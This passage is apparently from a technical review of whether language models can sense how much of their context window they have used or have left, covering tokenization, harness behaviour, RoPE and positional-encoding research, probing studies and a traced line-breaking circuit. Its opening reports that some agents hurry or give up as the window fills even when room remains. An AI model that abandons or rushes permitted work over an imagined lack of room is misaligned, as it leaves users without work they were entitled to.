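# Language Models' Awareness of Their Position in the Context Window and of the Context That Remains

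## What a context window is and what a model could know about its place in it

A large language model is a program that continues text, and its context window is the limit on how much text it can read and write in one request. Everything the model uses to produce an answer, apart from what it learned in training, has to fit in that window. Long conversations fill the window, and so do long tasks for AI agents, which are models that call tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, and read the results. Some developers report that agents hurry or give up as the window fills, as if they were short of room, sometimes when they are not. Whether a model can tell how full its window is therefore matters in practice as well as in theory.

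Whether a model is aware of its place in the context window is several separate questions. A model might estimate fairly well how much text it has processed but be unable to estimate where the limit lies, so evidence about the first ability is of little use in judging the second.

### Tokens, hidden states and the harness

Before a model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. In Meta's Llama 3, which has a vocabulary of 128 thousand tokens, "picture" is one token and "picnic" is two, "pic" and "nic" (*Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, 2025). A common rule of thumb, which *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026) repeats, is four characters of English per token. At that rate, 150,000 tokens are about 600,000 characters, the length of a long novel. But the rate varies with the tokenizer and the kind of text, and *How Long Is a Piece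 of String?* (2026) found that models with the same stated limit hold different lengths of text. Token counts are therefore specific to a model, and a model that estimated its position from the words in its context would need the right conversion rate.

A language model takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for each token that could come next. The serving software picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Most current models are transformers, which pass the tokens through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector of numbers for each token, called its hidden state, which combines information about that token with information from the tokens before it. A positional encoding commonly supplies the order of the tokens. The last token's hidden state at the top layer determines the prediction. Hidden states are the natural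 place to look for any internal record of how far along the sequence the model is.

By default, a model's only record of the earlier messages in a conversation is the transcript it receives with each request. OpenAI describes each request as independent and stateless, so an application continues a conversation by sending the earlier messages again with the new one. OpenAI can also store the conversation on its own servers so that the developer doesn't have to resend it, but the earlier tokens still count as input.

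The harness is the software that assembles all this. It writes the standing instructions (the system prompt), describes the available tools, adds the messages, runs any tool the model calls and pastes in the result. *Context windows*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, counts all of this material toward the window, along with images, documents and the model's output, including any reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI likewise defines the window as the maximum number of tokens in a single request, including input, output and reasoning tokens.

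### Four questions about the window

One can ask four things about a model's place in its window:

- How many tokens has it used?
- What is the limit?
- How many tokens remain?
- Is any earlier text missing?

Write t for the tokens used and C for the limit. The remaining context R is then

R = C − t

and t rises by one, and R falls by one, with every token the model writes.

People often conflate the first three questions. *Context Language Models* (2026) defines context length awareness as the ability to estimate how much of the context budget a model has consumed, and to decide when to edit or offload text. If consumption means a share of the budget, the model must estimate t/C, which requires both numbers. The accompanying test, however, compares the model's estimate with the provider's count of tokens in the prompt, which is t alone, so a model could score perfectly without any estimate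 of C.

Two other quantities are easy to confuse with these. One is the cap on a single response. Anthropic's models with a window of one million tokens can write at most 128,000 tokens per request, so they can't always use all of a large R in one response. The other is the total number of tokens an agent consumes over a whole task. Because the harness resends the history at every step, that total can far exceed C while t stays below it. Xu, Li and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers*, ran a simple agent on 75 office-style tasks with a limit of 128,000 tokens. It used 3.51 million tokens per task on average, over about 55 steps. An agent that judged how full its window was by how long it had been working would be badly wrong here.

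### Why the limit differs from the count

The model processes all t tokens, and each can affect the hidden states of the tokens after it. Information about the number of tokens so far could therefore reach those hidden states, but experiments are needed to show whether they contain anything like a usable count.

C has no such route. Whoever deploys the model chooses it. vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, takes the context length as a setting, and an operator can tell it to pick the longest one that fits in the graphics card's memory. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, has defaults that depend on that memory. Its *Context length* documentation page lists them: about 4,000 tokens for a card with less than 24 gibibytes, 32,000 for one with up to 48, and 256,000 above that. Under these defaults, switching to a card with more memory can increase C even though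 the model and the prompt stay the same.

The same is true of the large commercial models. Anthropic at one time offered a standard token budget of 200,000, with 500,000 for enterprise customers of its chat application and a million for eligible organisations in a trial. Developers could run some models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the million-token window by adding a line to the request header, which is outside the text that the model processes. The company's current documentation lists a 200,000-token window for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

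Suppose a harness sends the same 150,000-token prompt to the same model twice, once served with a 200,000-token window and once with a 1,000,000-token window. The prompt doesn't mention a limit.

| | Smaller window | Larger window |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens used, t | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Limit, C | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Remaining, R | 50,000 | 850,000 |

The model performs the same computation in both cases, so it produces the same hidden states and the same next-token probabilities. If asked how much room it has left, it will draw its answer from the same distribution, and no single figure can be right in both cases. So without a signal, no hidden state can distinguish the true R in one case from the true R in the other. At most, a model could represent t and an assumption about C, and that assumption has to come from training or from something in the text.

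Changing the context limit within the range a model already supports leaves no trace in the model's hidden states, but raising it beyond that range sometimes means altering the model's arithmetic. vLLM's *Qwen/Qwen3.6-35B-A3B*, a guide to running an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, gives a native window of 262,144 tokens. Its example command for one set of Intel cards sets the limit at 8,192. Raising the limit to about 1,010,000 requires a change to the model's rotary position embedding (RoPE), the component that makes attention depend on the distance between tokens. The usual version of that change applies the same factor to short prompts as to long ones, so a prompt of 150,000 tokens would produce somewhat different hidden states under the longer limit. A model would have to have learned to link that difference to the limit before it could use it to report one.

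Missing text poses a similar problem. When a conversation outgrows the window, what happens to it depends on the harness and the provider. OpenAI's interface by default rejects a request that is too long, but a developer can switch on automatic truncation, which, according to OpenAI's software documentation, drops items from the beginning of the conversation. Chat applications may discard the oldest messages on a rolling basis. An agent's harness may instead use compaction, which replaces the history with a summary. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes how Claude Code, the company's coding agent, continues from a compressed history plus the five files it opened most recently. Such changes to the context are not rare. In the runs by Xu and colleagues, the harness trimmed the simple agent's history 636 times over the 75 tasks.

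A prompt of 150,000 tokens may thus be a whole conversation or the end of one four times as long. If the harness cuts cleanly and leaves no notice, the two prompts can be identical. The argument about C then applies again, because the model performs the same computation on both prompts even though the correct answer differs. In practice, cuts are often less clean. A reply may remain after its question has been removed, or a later message may refer to a file that no longer appears. A prompt can therefore contain evidence that text is missing, though it rarely contains evidence of C.

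Removing text also lowers t, so R goes up again. Reaching the limit briefly interrupts the work if the harness compacts the context, but may end the task if it doesn't. A model that correctly reported R = 5,000 still couldn't determine which would happen unless the context indicated whether the harness compacts.

### Where a correct report could come from

Suppose the model has the smaller window from the example and correctly states that it has about 50,000 tokens left. Four sources could have contributed to this estimate.

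The model might represent position internally, through some feature of its hidden states that varies with t and that its answer depends on. This would be the most interesting finding, but it could explain only the 150,000. The model would still have to get the 200,000 from elsewhere.

A model could also estimate its position in the context window less directly, from visible cues. Anyone who read a transcript with sixty exchanges and three pasted reports could roughly estimate its length, and so could a second model that received the transcript as a document. Such an estimate is legitimate, but it is an inference about a text and involves no special access by the model to itself.

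The third possibility is that the harness supplies a token-budget signal, which is text in the context stating how many tokens the model has used or has left. The model can then repeat the figure or adjust it for the tokens that have come since. Of the four possibilities, only this one can reliably supply C. Few models receive this signal by default. Anthropic automatically provides a running count only to two of its older models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, though developers can set an explicit budget on models that support one. Xu and colleagues argue that agents cannot reliably infer the remaining budget from the prompt alone, and they propose displaying it.

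The remaining possibility is that a model learned what limit to expect from training text about language models, some of which gives figures. It may have learned that context windows hold 200,000 tokens, or that those of its own model family do, and it will be right if its operator has set the same limit. These expectations go out of date quickly. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts the window of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, at about 2,048 tokens and the largest more recent windows at a million. A model that learned from older text could act as though it were nearly out of room when most of its window was empty.

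A model can combine these sources, and to estimate R it usually must. For example, it might combine a sense of length from cues or hidden states with a limit learned in training. One correct answer therefore does not show which sources the model used. Two errors can even cancel, as when a model wrongly estimates t as 50,000 and C as 100,000, but the true R is 50,000.

### The interest for the study of self-report

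It is hard to study whether models can report on their own states, because they learn from human writing, which is full of people describing their thoughts and feelings. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model trained on these examples may make claims about its mental states without any internal examination. A fluent report of an inner state is therefore weak evidence that the model is in that state.

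Some states exist only in machines, so a model cannot report them simply by imitating human introspection. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) uses the example of temperature, a serving setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. When the experimenters asked one of Google's Gemini models about its temperature, it replied that it did not have a specific one and then described its training. On this account, an accurate answer counts as introspection only if the actual temperature helped cause it.

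Context position fits this argument well because humans have no context window, so a model describing how full its own is has no first-person human writing to copy. This only partly rules out copying, since people do write about running out of time or space on the page, and a model could imitate the manner of those passages or borrow from the many technical descriptions of context windows in its training data. The limit C is an even harder case than temperature. Temperature affects the text a model has already written, which the model can read back, whereas changing C has no effect on the output until generation reaches the limit and stops.

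The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence for introspection in general as mixed. In one experiment it covers, a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another, models' stated judgements about sentences corresponded no better to the probabilities they themselves assigned than to those assigned by other models. Unlike most candidates for introspection, context position can be checked exactly. The provider counts the tokens in each request, and an experimenter can set t to any value, fill the space with any text, and compare the model's report with the true number.

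## Token position inside transformer activations

A model can report its context position from an internal record only if its hidden states vary with position in a way it can use. Whether they do depends partly on how the transformer gets information about token order. The most common method, RoPE, supplies only the distances between tokens, but language models still get information about absolute position in other ways. Most measurements of this cover a few hundred or a few thousand tokens, far fewer than current context windows hold.

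### How token order enters the model

In each layer of a transformer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head computes a query, a key and a value from each token's hidden state. For the token at position t, the head scores every token up to t by taking the dot product of t's query with that token's key. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values. The causal mask is the rule that a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. With neither this mask nor a positional encoding, attention would ignore token order.

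The original 2017 transformer used an absolute encoding. Its input for the token at position j was e_j + p_j, where e_j is the token's embedding (the vector that represents the token) and p_j is a vector that represents the position. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) describes two versions. One computes p_j from sines and cosines of j. The other, which GPT-3 used, learns a separate vector for each position up to a fixed limit, so the model has none for later positions. In both versions, the hidden states contain position from the start, and a probe can easily read it. In *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026), probes on a model with absolute encodings and 512-token inputs explained 99% of the variance in position in the early layers but less than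 35% in the last layer.

RoPE acts on the queries and keys and leaves the embeddings unchanged. *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding* (Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the dominant approach in many frontier models, including Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3. Each attention head splits every query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. The pairs rotate at very different speeds. With Llama 3's settings, the fastest pair completes more than 5,000 turns over 32,768 tokens and the slowest about a hundredth of a turn, according to *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026). The fast pairs help distinguish neighbouring tokens, while the slow pairs barely change from one token to the next but shift gradually over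 the length of the text.

A third option is to use no positional encoding, so that attention scores depend only on content. On ten reasoning and copying tasks, Kazemnejad and colleagues found that small models without encodings handled unfamiliar lengths at least as well as models with them. Some current models use RoPE in some layers and no positional encoding in others. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) lists Command R7B and SmolLM3 as examples and places Llama 4 in the same general trend away from uniform RoPE.

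### Why RoPE alone cannot supply absolute position

Take one pair of coordinates. Let q be the query pair at position t, k the key pair at position s, θ the speed at which this pair rotates, and R(φ) a rotation by the angle φ. The pair contributes this much to the attention score:

[R(tθ) q]ᵀ [R(sθ) k] = qᵀ R(−tθ) R(sθ) k = qᵀ R((s − t)θ) k

The first step holds because transposing a rotation reverses it, and the second because the angles of successive rotations add. If a constant a is added to every position index, the difference (s + a) − (t + a) is still s − t, so the pair's contribution doesn't change. The same is true of every other pair, so the score, which is the sum of these contributions, doesn't change either.

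If the scores are the same, so are the weights and the head's output, and the next layer receives the same input. The same holds for every later layer, so a RoPE model that numbered its tokens from 50,000 instead of 1 would compute the same hidden states and make the same predictions.

This property holds exactly only when arithmetic has no rounding error. *When Precision Meets Position* (2024) found that bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, breaks the property, more so as the context gets longer, and that the first token contributes most to the error. The problem disappeared with 32-bit numbers. The rounding error carries some information about absolute position, but it seems an unlikely basis for counting tokens.

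Renumbering tokens is different from putting more text in front of them. If 50,000 extra tokens precede a sentence, every token in the sentence has 50,000 more keys to attend to and is 50,000 tokens further from the start of the text. Absolute position can therefore affect the activations in two ways. The causal mask limits the token at position t to t keys, so the number of tokens competing for a head's attention depends on position. RoPE also encodes the distance to a recognisable first token, which is equivalent to absolute position.

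Encoders are a useful comparison because they are transformers without a causal mask, so every token attends to the whole input. In *Give it Space!*, a probe on an encoder with RoPE explained at most 32% of the variance in position, and only 6% in the last layer. Such encoders could in principle compute a token's distance from the start of the text, but they mostly seem not to. This suggests that much of the position information in language models' activations comes from the causal mask.

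### Counting with no encoding at all

Kazemnejad and colleagues proved that a causal transformer without positional encodings can recover absolute position in its first layer. Their proof constructs suitable weights for a single attention head:

1. Every token's embedding has a 1 in its first coordinate. The second coordinate is 1 for the special token that begins the text and 0 for all others. The third is 0 for every token.
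2. The head computes its keys from the first coordinate only, so all the keys are identical. Whatever the query is, every visible token gets the same score, and softmax gives each of the t tokens a weight of 1/t.
3. The head computes its values from the second coordinate, so the first token has the value 1 and the others have the value 0.
4. The weighted average is therefore 1/t, and the head writes it into the empty third coordinate.
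5. The feed-forward network, which is the part of the layer that processes each token separately, converts 1/t into t. A wide enough network can learn that function.

The head outputs 0.25 at the fourth token and 0.1 at the tenth. The output falls because the first token's share of the attention shrinks as the attention is spread over more tokens, not because the head counts tokens one by one.

The trouble is that the output changes more and more slowly. The gap between neighbouring positions is

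1/t − 1/(t + 1) = 1/(t(t + 1))

and it soon becomes very small compared with the spacing of the numbers that a computer can store. Bfloat16 keeps only eight significant binary digits.

| | t = 10 | t = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Head's output, 1/t | 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| Gap to the next position | 0.009 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Spacing of bfloat16 numbers there | 0.0005 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |

At t = 10, the gap between the values for neighbouring positions is about 19 times the spacing between representable numbers, so the two values are clearly different. Neighbouring positions start to share a value at a little under 200 tokens, and at t = 100,000 about 600 consecutive positions share one. With 32-bit numbers, neighbouring positions would still have distinct values at t = 100,000.

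Limited precision rules out an exact token count, but a model could still have a rough sense of how full its window is. An uncertainty of 600 tokens in 100,000 is only 0.6%. Floating-point formats round in proportion to the size of the number, so a count that a model recovered from 1/t would stay within about half a percent of the truth at any practical length.

The construction is idealised in other ways that probably matter more. It reserves a coordinate that starts at zero. If that coordinate already held the value 1, adding 0.00001 would change nothing, because the next bfloat16 number above 1 is about 1.008. The construction also requires the head to attend evenly to all tokens. In a real head that gives some words more attention than others, the first token's share would depend on the text's content as well as its length.

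Theoretical work has found related limits. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) shows that a head with a fixed number of bits can't attend evenly over arbitrarily long sequences, but adds that real transformers have enough precision at practical lengths. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) describes a similar loss. As two sequences that differ only at the end get longer, their final representations grow closer, until the difference is too small for the number format to represent. The paper measured this in Google's Gemma 7B.

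A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training finds them. When Kazemnejad and colleagues compared attention patterns, their models without positional encodings most resembled models with a relative encoding and least resembled those with absolute encodings or RoPE. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022), however, found evidence of absolute position by training a probe on each layer of such models. The first-layer probe did no better than a random baseline, but probes could read position within four layers, and by the middle of the network they did about as well as on a model with learned position vectors. So trained models do encode absolute position in their hidden states, though they apparently build it up over several layers rather than in one step as in the proof.

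### Positional vectors in trained models

In 2024, Dong, Li and colleagues, in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, tried to isolate the part of a hidden state that depends on position. They ran a model on 32,000 text samples of equal length and, for each layer and each position, averaged the hidden states over all the samples. The average is the positional vector for that place, and whatever remains in a particular text is the semantic vector:

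hidden state = positional vector + semantic vector

The method further splits the positional vector into its mean over all positions and a positional basis, which is the offset of one position's vector from that mean. It assumes that averaging over texts removes the effect of their content. If texts tend to open in similar ways, some of that shared content will end up in the positional vectors of the first few tokens.

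To compare positional encodings, Dong and colleagues continued training TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 50 billion tokens with a context window of 2,048. This produced six variants, including one with RoPE and one with no encoding. After the first layer, only about the first four tokens had clearly distinct positional vectors, while those of later tokens looked much alike. By the seventh layer, the vectors were spread evenly across all positions. Positional information seemed to spread from the first few tokens to the rest.

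They tested this by deleting components of particular tokens inside the attention computation. They then recomputed the positional vectors of tokens after position 256 and measured their cosine similarity to the originals, where 1 means the same direction. They also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Before any deletion, perplexity was 6.06 for the RoPE model and 7.56 for the model without encodings.

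| Deleted component | RoPE: similarity | RoPE: perplexity | No encoding: similarity | No encoding: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positional vector, tokens 1–4 | 0.85 | 12.28 | −0.18 | over 1,000 |
| Positional basis, tokens 1–4 | 0.17 | over 1,000 | −0.18 | over 1,000 |
| Semantic vector, tokens 1–4 | 1.00 | 6.63 | 1.00 | 8.20 |
| Positional vector, tokens 4–256 | 0.99 | 6.24 | 0.91 | 13.36 |

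Dong and colleagues concluded that the first four tokens act as anchors from which later tokens get their positional information. The evidence is strong for the model without positional encodings. Deleting the positional vectors of the first four tokens severely degraded its performance, while deleting the vectors of about 250 later tokens did much less damage.

The RoPE results are harder to interpret. Deleting only the positional basis did far more harm than deleting the whole positional vector, which includes it. This may be because removing the basis leaves the first tokens with the vector of an average position, which gives later tokens a misleading anchor instead of none. The similarity of 0.85 is also weaker evidence than it seems. Positional vectors include the mean that all positions share, so two sets of vectors can point in similar directions even if individual positions have become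 hard to tell apart.

Another reason for caution is the attention sink, the large share of attention that heads in many models direct to the first token. Disturbing that token can break a model in ways that have little to do with counting. Dong and colleagues found that the sinks weakened sharply when they removed the positional vectors or the basis, so a perplexity above 1,000 need not mean that the model had simply lost track of position.

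They found that in the variants with local attention, where tokens could attend only to the previous 512 tokens, each layer extended the range of distinct positional vectors by about 512 tokens. All tokens beyond that range shared the same positional vector. A model that used only such layers could not register absolute position past 512 tokens times its number of layers. Layers that attend to the whole text remove this limit.

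Individual coordinates of the hidden states can also follow position, though noisily. *Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) fitted curves to single coordinates and usually found dozens or hundreds that rose or fell fairly steadily along the text. Some stayed close to the fitted curve, while others fluctuated widely around it.

### Does RoPE suppress positional vectors?

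Later work by Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) seems to contradict all this. In *Deconstructing Positional Information*, they report that RoPE removes explicit positional directions from the hidden states after the early layers. They trained six-layer transformers to find two trigger words in a random sequence and classify the distance between them. In a model with absolute encodings, subtracting the position vectors at each layer reduced accuracy more than subtracting random vectors of the same size. In a hybrid with absolute encodings at the input and RoPE in its attention, this difference vanished after the second layer.

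But the two studies measure different things. Dong and colleagues estimated a new positional vector at every layer from that layer's hidden states, while Gu and colleagues followed the fixed set of vectors that they had added at the input. A network could transform those vectors into other directions after two layers. Subtracting the originals would then do no special harm, even though the hidden states still encoded position in a new form.

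Dong and colleagues tested whether average hidden states vary with position, whereas Gu and colleagues tested whether accuracy on a task depends on a given direction. Gu and colleagues' task required only the distance between two words, which RoPE supplies directly, so the model had little need to keep absolute position. Both findings may well be right, since RoPE could make an added position signal redundant for tasks about distance while the causal mask still leaves absolute position in a language model's hidden states. Applying the averaging method to the small hybrid model would help settle the question.

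More recent work on ordinary language models supports this reading but suggests that the effect on attention is mostly confined to the start of the text. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, studied Llama, Qwen and Mistral models on passages of 256 tokens. They predicted each attention score from the distance between the two tokens, with a free parameter for every distance, and then measured how much adding absolute position improved the prediction.

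The improvement averaged only 1.4% to 1.8% of the variance across all heads. It was 25% to 31% for the first five positions, fell steeply over the first 25 tokens, and was 0.3% for tokens after the 200th. Switching off the causal mask cut the average effect to 9% to 35% of its original size, which fits the idea that much of it comes from the number of tokens sharing the attention. That number changes quickly in relative terms at the start of a text and very slowly later. The content of the text made little difference in Llama, where the effect was about the same on random tokens as on Wikipedia articles.

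This suggests that attention in these models responds to absolute position mainly near the beginning of the context, where information about how full the window is has no use. Position may still be readable from hidden states after 25 tokens, because the result covers only attention scores.

### List order and long contexts

Enouen and Galhotra's September 2026 probes cover newer designs but test a different quantity. Each prompt listed 20 boxes with an object in each, and the probe had to identify a box's place in the list from the hidden state at the box's name. Enouen and Galhotra compared three 665-million-parameter models that handled position differently, all with a training length of 16,000 tokens. The probe was right 94.8% of the time on the model with RoPE in every layer. It was right 82.7% of the time on a hybrid with RoPE only in layers that attend to the previous 128 tokens and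 no position encoding in layers that attend to everything. A control probe that had to identify the object in the box scored about 99% on both models.

The third box in a list is still third if 100,000 tokens of other text come before the list, so a model could represent list order perfectly without representing how much of its context window it had used. The result is still a reason not to assume that findings from uniform RoPE models apply to the hybrids that developers now release, since the hybrid's hidden states recorded order less clearly.

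No published study appears to give an error figure for a probe of absolute position in a current model at 100,000 tokens or more. The nearest measurement is by Huber, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Short Data, Long Context*. They repeated one block of 2,048 tokens 64 times, for a total of 131,072 tokens, and ran the sequence through Llama 4 Scout. They then compared the hidden state of the same word in each copy with the one in the first copy. Because the copies were identical, differences between them could not come from the content.

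The hidden states differed, and the differences grew from layer to layer. They didn't grow steadily along the text, since some later copies were more similar to the first than some earlier ones were. Position also slightly affected the model's predictions. The ten most likely next tokens stayed largely the same, but their probabilities and order fluctuated.

Huber and colleagues attribute these differences to RoPE alone. That can't be quite right. By the shift argument, a copy that could not attend to the others would have the same attention scores at any position, apart from rounding error. If later copies could attend to earlier ones, they had more preceding text to attend to, and the causal mask could account for some of the difference. In either case, the experiment shows that hidden states vary over a context of realistic length, but not how accurately position can be read from them.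 Similarity to the first copy is a single number, and a probe that used the whole vector might recover position much more accurately.

Wu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect difficulty at such lengths. A head that relies on RoPE's fast pairs can separate neighbouring positions, but its ranking of words becomes unstable as the distance grows. If it relies on the slow pairs instead, the ranking stays stable but the head can't detect small differences in position. Under their assumptions, any given comparison between two words has a length beyond which at least one of these problems is unavoidable. As with the 1/t example, though, telling neighbouring tokens apart requires much finer precision than telling a half-full window from a nearly full one.

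### What a successful probe shows

If a probe predicts position accurately on texts it hasn't seen, the hidden states contain information about position. In a causal transformer, this can happen without any training. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) took a transformer with random weights and no positional encoding, froze it, and fed it random vectors instead of text. A probe could still predict position from the hidden states, and did so more accurately the more layers the network had. The same probe result on a trained model is therefore weak evidence that training produced a position counter, and even weaker evidence that the model uses one.

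Interventions are needed to show that a model uses the position information in its activations. Ruscio and colleagues found the direction in a Llama model's hidden states that best predicted position, and removed it. This reduced the influence of absolute position on attention by only 3%, whereas switching off 52 randomly chosen heads reduced it by 17%. Position may be spread over many directions, so that removing one leaves most of the information intact. Still, the direction a probe finds need not be the one the model uses. For a shorter quantity, the length of the current line, researchers have traced a circuit that does use the model's count.

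A model that uses position in attention may still be unable to state it. The probes lost accuracy in the final layers of models both with and without explicit positional encodings, which suggests that models discard much of this information before they produce a word. They might convert it into a number in earlier layers, but ordinary text rarely rewards them for this. Even simple operations on position can be hard to learn. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues trained a RoPE model to name the character a given number of places to the left or right of another in a short string. It averaged 11% accuracy, although RoPE encodes that kind of distance. To show that a model's stated position draws on its hidden states, an experimenter would have to change the positional information inside the model without changing the text, and see whether the stated number changed.

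## Internal counts of length used and length left

A successful probe for position doesn't show that a model uses the information. Researchers have shown that a model uses its count of one short length, the current line of text, by tracing how it counts, compares the count with a limit and acts on the result. Other researchers have found that hidden states partly predict how much more a model will write before it stops on its own. Both findings are closer to awareness of remaining space than a record of absolute position is, but neither involves a limit set outside the text.

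### How Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines

Source code, email archives and court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width, so a model that learns to predict such text has to learn where the lines break. The model can't see a margin, and it receives tokens as numbers that don't include their lengths in characters. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) worked out how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model predicted the correct breaks with high probability.

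The main example is a passage wrapped at 50 characters. The first line has 49 characters and the second has 47. The third line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42 characters. The next word should be "aluminum", but adding it and the space before it would bring the line to 51 characters, so the correct next token is a line break. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the model should write "tin", which brings the line to only 46 characters.

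The model gets to this decision in five steps:

1. It adds up token lengths. Each token's embedding carries information about its length in characters, and attention heads in the first two layers combine the tokens since the last line break into a count, here about 42.
2. It infers the line width. At each line break, a partly different set of heads counts the characters since the previous break, so the hidden states there record how long the earlier lines were.
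3. It compares the two. In what Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, the query carries the current count and the key carries the line width. The attention score is high when the count is slightly below the width.
4. It estimates the characters left. Each boundary head responds most at a different distance from the edge. One head alone would confuse 5 characters left with 17, but the sum of several heads separates them.
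5. It tests whether the next word fits. Late in the network, the model combines the characters left with the length of the word it is about to write. If the word is too long, the probability of a line break goes up.

The model forms the count in the first step by adding together rough estimates. For about the first four tokens of a line, one head in the first layer attends to the last line break and contributes evidence for a count of 5 to 20 characters. Around eight tokens in, it no longer attends to the break and defaults to a count of about 40, which it adjusts according to whether the recent tokens are short or long. The proof by Kazemnejad and colleagues uses a similar method, in which a head estimates position from the share of attention that the first token receives. Here the line break takes the first token's place. Five heads in the first layer together account for 93% of the variance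 in the true count, and eleven heads across the first two layers account for 97%.

Gurnee and colleagues also averaged the hidden states for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a twisting curve, and six directions capture 95% of the variation among them. A straight line would work less well, because 150 distinguishable points on it would have to be either very close together or spread over a very large range. The curve also lets a boundary head compare counts with line widths by rotating the curve of counts until each count lines up with a slightly larger width.

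The count is approximate. Probes trained to pick out the exact count were typically off by about 5 characters. The model's features for the count (patterns of activation that a separate analysis network picks out) also respond to wider ranges as the line gets longer, so the count becomes less precise.

### Testing whether the model uses the count

A linear probe on the hidden states after the second layer explained 98.5% of the variance in the character count (R² = 0.985). By itself, this result shows only that the hidden states contain information about the count.

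Gurnee and colleagues then erased the directions that carry the count. The model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break, which suggests that these directions carry little else the model needs.

A second experiment changed the count without changing the text. At the end of the "aluminum" passage, the experimenters subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another:

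new activation = old activation − average for 42 characters + average for c characters

The researchers made this swap in three early layers, at the last two tokens. Altering only the six-dimensional part of the activation changed whether the model broke the line. Similarly swapping the estimate of characters left also changed the prediction.

The third test used the mechanism to predict a mistake. Some of the counting heads, which normally attend from one line break to the previous one, also attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in listings of code changes. In those listings, it makes sense to start counting from somewhere other than the line break. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" passage, with the line lengths unchanged, disrupted the prediction of a line break, which previously had a probability of 0.79. The experimenters tested 180 two-character strings, and most had a moderate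 effect and left the line break as the top prediction. The few that seriously disrupted the prediction mostly looked like code or separators, and strings that the counting heads attended to more tended to be more disruptive. Some of this may be because code-like strings make wrapped prose less likely in general. But "@@" also led the model to wrong answers when the experimenters directly asked it to compare two lengths, which is harder to explain that way.

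This evidence is much stronger than a probe result because the researchers can trace the quantity from the token lengths to the printed line break, change it along the way, and see the expected change in behaviour. The comparable evidence for token position is weak, because Ruscio and colleagues found that removing the direction that best predicted position had little effect.

Gurnee and colleagues didn't establish how the model handles its own uncertainty or how it combines the widths of several earlier lines. It might use the longest line or a moving average. They also studied the full mechanism in only one model.

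### From a line to a context window

In one respect, line breaking requires what a model would need to judge its remaining context. The model has a count, a limit and the difference between them, and it changes its behaviour when the difference is small. The result shows that a transformer can learn to do this.

The count covers at most 150 characters, however, or roughly 40 tokens. The heads that build it each cover only a few tokens, and it is hard to see how the same arrangement could extend to 150,000 tokens. The count also restarts at every line break, which keeps the numbers small and gives the model many chances to learn it, since a single page of wrapped text contains dozens of lines. A context window fills gradually and reaches its limit at most once before the text ends or is shortened.

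The most important difference is that a model can infer the line width from the text, but a prompt contains no comparable evidence of the context limit. Each completed line in the "aluminum" passage shows that one word fitted and the next did not. If someone rewrapped the passage at 60 characters, the text would change and the model could adapt. However, an operator can change the context limit without changing the text.

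### Forecasting the length of the reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer and close it with a special marker. If the reasoning will have N tokens in total and the model has written i of them, N − i tokens are left. This number differs from the remaining context R because the model determines N by producing the closing marker.

Companies that serve models would like to know early how long a response will be, because they have to reserve memory for tokens the model hasn't generated yet. *OUTLETS* (2026) distinguishes between predicting the length once, from the prompt, and updating the prediction during generation. The model's hidden states help with both.

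Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, trained a linear probe to predict the length of a model's reasoning from the hidden state just before the first word of that reasoning. On competition mathematics problems, the correlation between predicted and actual length was above 0.8 for models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They describe this as planning, but difficulty is a simpler explanation. Hard problems need longer solutions, so a model's representation of difficulty contains most of the information a probe needs to predict length.

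Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, tested for simple explanations of this kind. On a set of school arithmetic problems, always guessing the median length of Llama 3.1 8B's answers gave an average error of 58.7 tokens. A predictor that used only the prompt's length and vocabulary had an error of 50.5, and a probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt had an error of 42.3. So the prompt's length and vocabulary alone gave about half of the probe's improvement over the constant guess. No predictor that uses only the prompt could have been perfect, because ten answers to the same question differed in length by about 35 tokens.

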